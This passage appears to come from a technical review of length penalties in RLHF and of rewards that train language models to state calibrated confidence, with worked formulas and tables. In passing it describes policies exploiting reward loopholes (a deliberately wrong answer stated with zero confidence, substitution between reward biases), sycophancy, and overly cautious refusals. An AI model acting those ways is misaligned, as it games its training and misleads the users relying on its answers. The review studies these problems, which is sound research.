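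The verbose answers were less accurate than the concise ones. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, they included a smaller share of the correct answer's wording, by 27.6 percentage points on average. This measure favours long answers, which have more chances to include the right words, so it probably understates the gap. The models were also more uncertain when they gave verbose answers, on all five datasets. The researchers measured uncertainty from token probabilities for open models and from variation among repeated answers for closed ones.

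Zhang and colleagues sorted the excess words into five types: vague wording, repetition of the question, lists of possible answers, needless detail and needless formatting. For example, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes. A list of guesses is a sign of doubt, but explicit hedges such as "I'm not sure" are not among the five types. The study links doubt to length more than to hedging, and difficult questions could cause both the doubt and the length. A length penalty that removed only this kind of filler might help readers, since participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more.

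### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested what such a penalty does to a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with the reward

r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

Here r is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised hedges heavily in Fein and colleagues' tests. The penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8. The researchers did four 600-step training runs at each value, each with a different random seed. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.02 and limited answers to 256 tokens.

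The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of answers, in this case four, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The original version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. An invented group shows how the penalty changes which answers training favours:

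| Tokens | Reward model's score | Difference from group average, λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 14 | +3.0 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| 200 | 10 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| 160 | 11 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 120 | 9 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +2.8 |

A length penalty of λ = 8 changes the answer that training most strongly favours from the longest, which the reward model scored highest, to the shortest, which it scored lowest.

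After training, the researchers measured calibration on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without multiple-choice options. They used a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* that requests a guess and the probability that it is right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the guesses. They also tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for the runs without a penalty and with the largest one:

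| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
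| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

RLHF without a length penalty left accuracy and calibration close to where they had been before training, so in this set-up the penalty caused the damage.

Most of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the largest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04. The fall in AUROC is a separate problem, because it means the model's confidence also became less informative about which answers were correct.

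### What the experiment leaves unexplained

The loss of accuracy is the largest effect and the most puzzling. The TriviaQA prompt calls for only a guess and a probability, so the answers should already have been short, with little for the penalty to cut. Accuracy held steady on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

The penalised policies may have failed more often to give a usable answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider an increase unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with a reference. However, a refusal would fail that comparison and count as wrong. With λ at 8, they also report an ECE of 0.41 and a gap of 0.43 between average confidence and accuracy. ECE cannot be lower than this gap if both are calculated on the same answers, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding. Some answers may have lacked a readable probability and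 so counted towards accuracy but not ECE.

The length penalty does not directly favour higher stated confidence, because "0.84" takes as many tokens as "0.80". The training prompts were ordinary requests that did not ask about confidence, so the higher numbers must be a side effect of something else that training changed. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedges, which this type of reward model already scores low, and that the model becomes more confident in general. They did not count hedges before and after training, so the removal of hedges is an assumption. They also did not test whether the reward model scores high stated confidence above low stated confidence in this policy's answers.

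At the largest penalty, 0.08 per token, cutting 32 tokens raised the reward by about as much as adding invented details did when Wang and colleagues tested the same reward model. This penalty more than cancelled the growth in length from RLHF, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. With λ at 4, the average length returned almost to its original value. Confidence and ECE were slightly higher and accuracy slightly lower than without a penalty, but Lamparth and colleagues describe the changes in calibration as at or near the limit of statistical significance. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for pushing answers below their original length than for stopping them from growing.

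The 256-token limit may have made the penalty more harmful. Unpenalised answers averaged 204 tokens, so they had little room for padding. If a chatbot's answers were much longer than necessary, a penalty could remove a lot of padding before it removed anything useful. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With only four seeds, the confidence interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and all the runs used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

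### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues treat the result as a case of a general problem they call reward bias substitution. A developer reduces a reward model's reliance on one surface feature, and the policy changes another instead, with no gain in true quality. They use a simple mathematical model to explain how this can happen.

Suppose every answer has a length L, an expressed confidence C and a true quality Q. The reward model's score is

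r = aL + bC + qQ,

but only the last term reflects what people want. Across the answers of the policy before training, each feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of L and C is ρ, the covariance of L and Q is κ, and C and Q are uncorrelated.

Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β), as the optimal policy does, moves the average of every feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The average confidence becomes (ρa + b)/β. If the developer removes the reward for length, a becomes zero and the average confidence becomes b/β. The correction has changed it by

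−ρa/β.

When longer answers tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and the correction raises confidence. By the same reasoning, the correction changes average quality by −κa/β, so quality falls if longer answers tend to be better.

Take ρ = −0.3, κ = 0.2, a = 0.2, b = 0.1, q = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The averages, in standard deviations from the starting point, are:

| Feature | With the reward for length | After its removal | Change |
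|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.3 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| Confidence | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Quality | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |

The change in confidence does not depend on b, so it would be the same if confidence had no effect on the reward. The reward for confidence stays the same in this model, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure as moving from one feature to another. Rewarding length had lowered confidence, because long answers contained more doubt, and the correction removed that effect.

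A penalty can do more than cancel the reward for length. Lowering the weight on length by k changes confidence by −ρk/β, so larger penalties have larger effects. The experiment fits this pattern, with average confidence of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 at the three values of λ. But this explanation holds only if ρ is negative in the policy's own answers, and Lamparth and colleagues did not measure ρ in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If its longer answers had sounded more confident, the formula would predict that the penalty lowers confidence.

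The same reasoning applies to any feature that varies with length, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly. They used only posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, but the training experiment showed no clear effect of this kind. When a user questioned its correct answers, the policy abandoned 58% of them without a penalty, 65% with λ at 4 and 60% with λ at 8. This is only a partial test, because giving way under questioning is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct.

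Another experiment had a different result. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) applied a fixed length penalty during PPO to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. That is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, although the evidence was a set of examples rather than a measured comparison with unpenalised policies. This result suggests that the side effects of a length penalty depend on the reward model and the policy.

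### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the problem

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of test answers. They may measure how often the reward model prefers the better answer, or how strongly its scores still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measurement can guarantee that the correction will work in training.

Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set, but four different starting policies. In the adapted version below, a, b, q and β all equal 1, and the policies differ only in how length goes together with confidence and quality in their answers:

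| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same test answers and rewards, so every score calculated from them is also the same. Adding test questions or knowing each test answer's true quality exactly would not help, because the outcome depends on how the features vary together in the policy's own answers, which the test set does not contain.

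The theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known. A developer can then weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy almost never gives.

Despite this result, ordinary test scores can still be useful predictors, although they guarantee nothing. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which trained ten reward models and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

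A second theorem identifies measurements that are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. A developer has to optimise one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their answers for true quality and for every surface feature of concern. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since these changes define the outcomes, but it is useful as a checklist. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting policy from a different model family. Best-of-N or a short training run can replace full training.

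Even this procedure covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and it needs a trustworthy measure of quality. The choice of quality measure can change the conclusion. In the length-penalty experiment, the largest penalty lowered the TriviaQA score by 15 percentage points but did not lower the MMLU score.

### The record of published corrections

The 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed all fall short of the second theorem's requirements, in three different ways:

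- **Quality fell in at least one setting (5 works).** Singhal and colleagues' length balancing, the same method as tested by Bu and colleagues, and the length-penalised form of DPO are in this group. The other two are Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection, which had failures in the best-of-64 re-test.
- **Quality rose, but side effects were not ruled out (12 works).** ODIN and Zhao and colleagues' curve-fitting method are examples.
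- **The effect on a policy's quality was missing or not isolated (13 works).** SimPO is one of these.

None of the 30 papers measured how confident the resulting policy sounded, though a few measured other behaviour. One tested how often harmless requests were refused under CROME, a 2026 method that adds edited answers to the training data. With best-of-N selection, these refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the uncorrected reward model.

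The survey shows a gap in the evidence, not that the corrections failed. Most of the 12 works in the middle group may well describe real improvements, and many of the methods were published before Lamparth and colleagues set their standard. The gap matters most for length corrections, because a change in length is likely to affect expressed confidence.

### Instructions to be brief

A developer can also shorten a model's answers without further training, by telling it to be concise. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, compared neutral and concise instructions in its multilingual benchmark, *Phare* (2025). The news site DIGIT quotes the company as finding that instructions to be brief made most of the models it tested less factually reliable. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination (inventing false information) fell by 20%.

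ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations* reports Giskard's explanation that correcting a false assumption takes space. If a user asks why some event happened in 1850 when it never happened, a model can invent a reason in one sentence, but a good reply has to reject the premise and explain what is wrong with it. Brevity therefore favours the false answer even when no reward model is involved.

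This supports the idea that pressure for short answers can reduce accuracy, but it does not explain the fall on TriviaQA, where the questions rarely contain a false premise and a few words can fully answer them. The comparison also measured false statements, not confidence. The models date from early 2025, and later ones may handle short replies better. An instruction affects only the conversation it appears in, whereas a penalty during training changes how the model answers everyone, including users who ask for detail.

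### Length penalties in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often penalise length to reduce the cost. These models learn from problems with checkable answers, so the penalty can depend on whether the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form:

reward = 1 − γ × (number of tokens) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

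Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty that rewarded short answers whether or not they were right. Here, a short wrong answer earns nothing, which removes one danger of that penalty.

Training can still discourage correct answers. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a group contains two wrong answers and two correct ones, of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.275. The long correct answer falls below that average, so GRPO makes it less likely. If a problem can only be solved with long reasoning, the policy may lose the ability to solve it.

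*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), in which a penalty applied throughout training caused reasoning to collapse.

Other results are more favourable. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using a length penalty designed to be gentler on hard problems. It describes cases where the reasoning became 90% shorter and the answer was still correct. The larger model shortened its reasoning much more than the smaller one. Much reasoning text is evidently unnecessary, at least on easier problems, so a length penalty does not have to reduce accuracy.

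These findings concern accuracy, and a model can stay accurate while its confidence becomes less reliable. There is some reason to expect this in reasoning models, whose long chains of thought often include doubts, changes of direction and alternative solutions, according to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite. A length penalty could remove these before it affected the final answer. Any test of this would need a control trained without the penalty, because *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards damages calibration by itself.

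## Rewards that make stated confidence match accuracy

Right-or-wrong rewards are the same whatever confidence a model states, and many reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. Training can instead reward a model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right. Some methods do this within preference training. Others use questions with known answers and score the stated confidence against whether the answer was correct. This gives a stronger guarantee that confidence will match accuracy, but covers fewer kinds of question.

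### Two repairs to PPO

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO that need no answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model:

1. Collect preference pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that requests a confidence score from 0 to 10.
3. Make two copies of each answer, one ending with a random high score and one with a random low score.
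4. Fine-tune an existing reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the chosen answer and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one.
5. Run PPO with the new reward model.

The loss in step 4 is

−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

If the reward model adds a bonus b to every high-confidence answer, the loss is −ln σ(b) − ln σ(−b), which is lowest when b is zero. The model can lower the loss further only by linking confidence to quality. After training with this loss, Leng and colleagues' reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers and ranked ordinary answers about as well as before.

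PPO-C keeps the old reward model and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores what is left, and compares that score r̂ with a running average Δ of recent scores. The policy then receives

r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 3, full confidence raises its reward to 5 and zero confidence lowers it to 1. If the answer scores −1, full confidence lowers the reward to −3 and zero confidence raises it to 1.

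Because the reward in this formula is linear in s, the best confidence is always 0 or 1, and a policy that maximised the reward would never say 60%. Leng and colleagues do not discuss this weakness. The formula also compares an answer with the recent average, which does not show whether the answer is correct.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. The comparison run used the same confidence prompts with the original reward model.

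| Test | ECE, original reward | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | AUROC, PPO-M | AUROC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

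Both methods lowered ECE on all six tests. Each also raised AUROC on five of the six, where it had been between 0.50 and 0.52 with the original reward, but AUROC stayed close to chance on most of them. The models became less confident on average, but their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than before. On GSM8K they solved about one problem in ten and still stated more than 90% confidence.

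Any loss in chat quality was small. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, its scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. Mistral 7B improved slightly on MT-Bench with both methods. On Arena-Hard, it lost 0.6 points with PPO-M and gained 0.9 with PPO-C. The training prompts may explain some of the losses, since MT-Bench scores fell as Leng and colleagues added the same confidence instruction to more of them.

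A later comparison was less favourable. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, compared with 0.346 for Llama 3 8B without calibration training. The PPO-M model also answered fewer questions correctly than this baseline (57% against 63%), so the models differed in more than calibration.

### Projecting out the penalty on hedges

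Fein and colleagues applied their projection method to the hedging test described earlier, removing the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones. All five reward models then scored hedged answers more favourably. A reward model still scored the plain version of the right answer higher if it could rank the right answer above the wrong one, but it now scored the hedged version higher if it ranked them incorrectly. The reward models evidently had some information about their own reliability that the general penalty on hedges had obscured. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

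The results were less consistent for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". Fein and colleagues removed a direction for each label and varied the strength of the removal, where 1.0 removes the whole component. The table gives the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer:

| Reward model | Before | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
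|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the correlation more than doubled for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell by more than half for the two reward models built on Llama, which had started with the highest correlations. Fein and colleagues suggest that in such models the direction carries real information about confidence as well as the bias. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model on questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the corrected rewards, so the effect on its hedging is unknown.

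### Why the Brier penalty favours honesty

With an answer key, a developer can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule from weather forecasting. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

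| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

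The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this. A model whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being right would earn −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.24 at 60%. It could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes that incentive.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often could not know the answer. The last three columns of the table show averages over six tests on other subjects.

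| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The classifier is a second language model of the same size that estimates whether the first one is right. RLCR did slightly better using only one model. It also raised AUROC by more than the repairs to PPO did, though on a different model and different tests. After training on mathematics, RLCR and the classifier reached the same ECE (0.10, compared with 0.26 for right-or-wrong rewards), but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR). Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar subjects,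 where RLCR's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question still tended to add up to more than 100%.

RLCR also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, so either the reward or the extra thinking could have improved calibration. A model trained with right-or-wrong rewards had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to write the same analysis, so thinking alone did little to improve calibration. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, and its answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 92 for the right-or-wrong model. The full analysis lowered ECE to 0.03 but took 249 tokens. A length penalty would discourage most of that text but would have little effect on the number alone.

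*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. After training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

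### The logarithmic rule and a loss on confidence tokens

*Rewarding Doubt* uses another proper scoring rule. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it too is highest on average when q equals p. This rule penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily. At a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67 for stating 0.6, −0.98 for 0.9 and −1.85 for 0.99. Because ln q goes to negative infinity as q approaches 0, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence just short of 0 and 1.

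Adding a reward for correctness to this rule can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports that confidence would receive 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 it could get from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no bound. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem by generating the answer first and holding it fixed, so that training changes only the confidence.

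On TriviaQA, this training cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). The model therefore already contained much of the information about which answers were right, and training taught it to state that information. Transfer to other subjects was mixed. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

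Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. When the model is about to state its confidence as a percentage, it assigns a probability w_i to each whole number i from 0 to 100. ConfTuner reads these probabilities and minimises

Σ w_i × (y − i/100)²,

the Brier score averaged over every number the model might have said. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the average of (i/100 − p)². The minimum puts all the probability on the number closest to p, for example 67 for an answer that is right two times in three.

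Li and colleagues trained three chatbots on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | Average ECE on all five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

The method worked far less well on Qwen, which remained badly overconfident even on the dataset it had trained on. A proper scoring rule determines which confidence is best but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

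Li and colleagues also asked the trained models for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage. These labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than labels from models trained with two earlier methods, but slightly less well than the percentages did. Training on numbers can therefore carry over to simple words when models are prompted for them.

### Announcing the penalty for a wrong answer

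Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, and Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

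| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between users and applications for a general test to capture. Announcing the threshold avoids having to settle on one value, because at every threshold the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds it. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because adding a new test of honesty would leave the incentive to guess on existing ones.

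The rule can also serve as a training reward, but an early attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. This method put random thresholds in the training prompts, and the resulting model made errors at the same rate whatever the threshold, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026).

He and colleagues trace this to GRPO, which usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two wrong answers and two replies of "I don't know", the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0 with a threshold of 0.5, and −9, −9, 0 and 0 with a threshold of 0.9. GRPO converts both sets to −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

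Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Very large penalties could then destabilise training, so RLEC gradually scales the rewards down until the reward is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. This scaling doesn't change the best choice at any threshold. The scaled rewards are also closely related to RLCR's. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, and t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average reward is then q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, exactly half the RLCR reward in each case.

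With RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter model declined 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required at the highest threshold. Obscure facts were the main weakness. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell below the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, out of a possible 45. He et al. also gave RLCR an external rule that replaced low-confidence answers with abstentions. With this rule, RLCR did better than RLEC at 4 billion parameters but worse at 30 billion, on a score that balances right answers against errors.

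### Blanket doubt and crowded confidence

A natural objection is that models might collect these rewards by doubting everything. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Under RLCR, its average reward would be:

| Behaviour | Average reward | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Always states 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Always states 60% | 0.36 | 0 |
| States 90% or 30%, as appropriate | 0.45 | 0 |

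Expressing the same doubt about every answer earns less reward than giving higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. But it still gains 0.16 of the available 0.25 points and is easier to learn, so training could stall there. The model would then have a very low expected calibration error (ECE), even though its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

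Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of such a stall. Before any calibration training, three reasoning models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, whether right or wrong. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept stating one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

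The cause is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already says. If w_i is the probability of stating confidence level i, u_i the average reward for doing so and J the average over all levels, the push towards that level is

w_i × (u_i − J).

If the model states a confidence level only once in a thousand answers, training raises that level's probability very little, even when it is the right level. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss is the same expression with the opposite sign. ConfTuner uses the probabilities of all the levels instead of sampling one, which removes sampling noise, but its updates to rare levels are still small. Preference training that has already made low stated confidence rare may therefore make calibration harder to fix later.

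Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They balanced the training data across target values and trained the model to copy only the reasoning that led to right answers.

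| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths, AUROC | Maths, ECE | Other subjects, AUROC | Other subjects, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The first two rows show that RLCR raised AUROC on these benchmarks even without CalibSFT, so crowding limited the improvement but did not prevent it. CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC with the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried.

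### Answers that are hard to check

All the rewards based on known answers require each answer to be marked right or wrong, but much of what people ask chatbots has no reference answer. Even trivia can be hard to grade. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked every apparent error that two models made on 100 TriviaQA questions. Automatic grading had marked seven right answers wrong, for instance because the reference answer gave a fuller version of a name. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia, and overturned 15 of its 20 verdicts that a claim was false.

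Grader mistakes would distort training as well as measurement. If a model is right 95% of the time and the grader rejects one right answer in twenty, training with a proper scoring rule leads the model to state about 90% confidence, the probability that the grader will approve. PPO-M and PPO-C don't need a grader, but PPO-M treats a sound answer that lost to an excellent one as an answer that should get low confidence.

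Meyer and colleagues' results also suggest that some current models need less calibration training for simple questions. Without any such training by the researchers, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 on the corrected trivia questions, and AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Each made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are imprecise. Asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right, or merely rewording the request, changed the stated confidence in the same answer by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and moved it across an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. In the biographies, DeepSeek Flash's confidence averaged 92% for supported claims and 83% for false ones, but only five claims were false.

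### From numbers to prose

A model can learn to give calibrated confidence numbers without changing how it words its answers. RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and ConfTuner score the answer and the number, so a model could write "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", add "confidence: 30%" and receive no penalty for stating the date as fact. If the interface hides the number, or the user never requests one, the reader sees only the assertion.

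Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging a model's prose by its effect on readers. A reader sees a passage, then estimates the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The passage is linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated. Under this definition, a passage can mix hedges, percentages and plain statements, and express different degrees of doubt about different claims.

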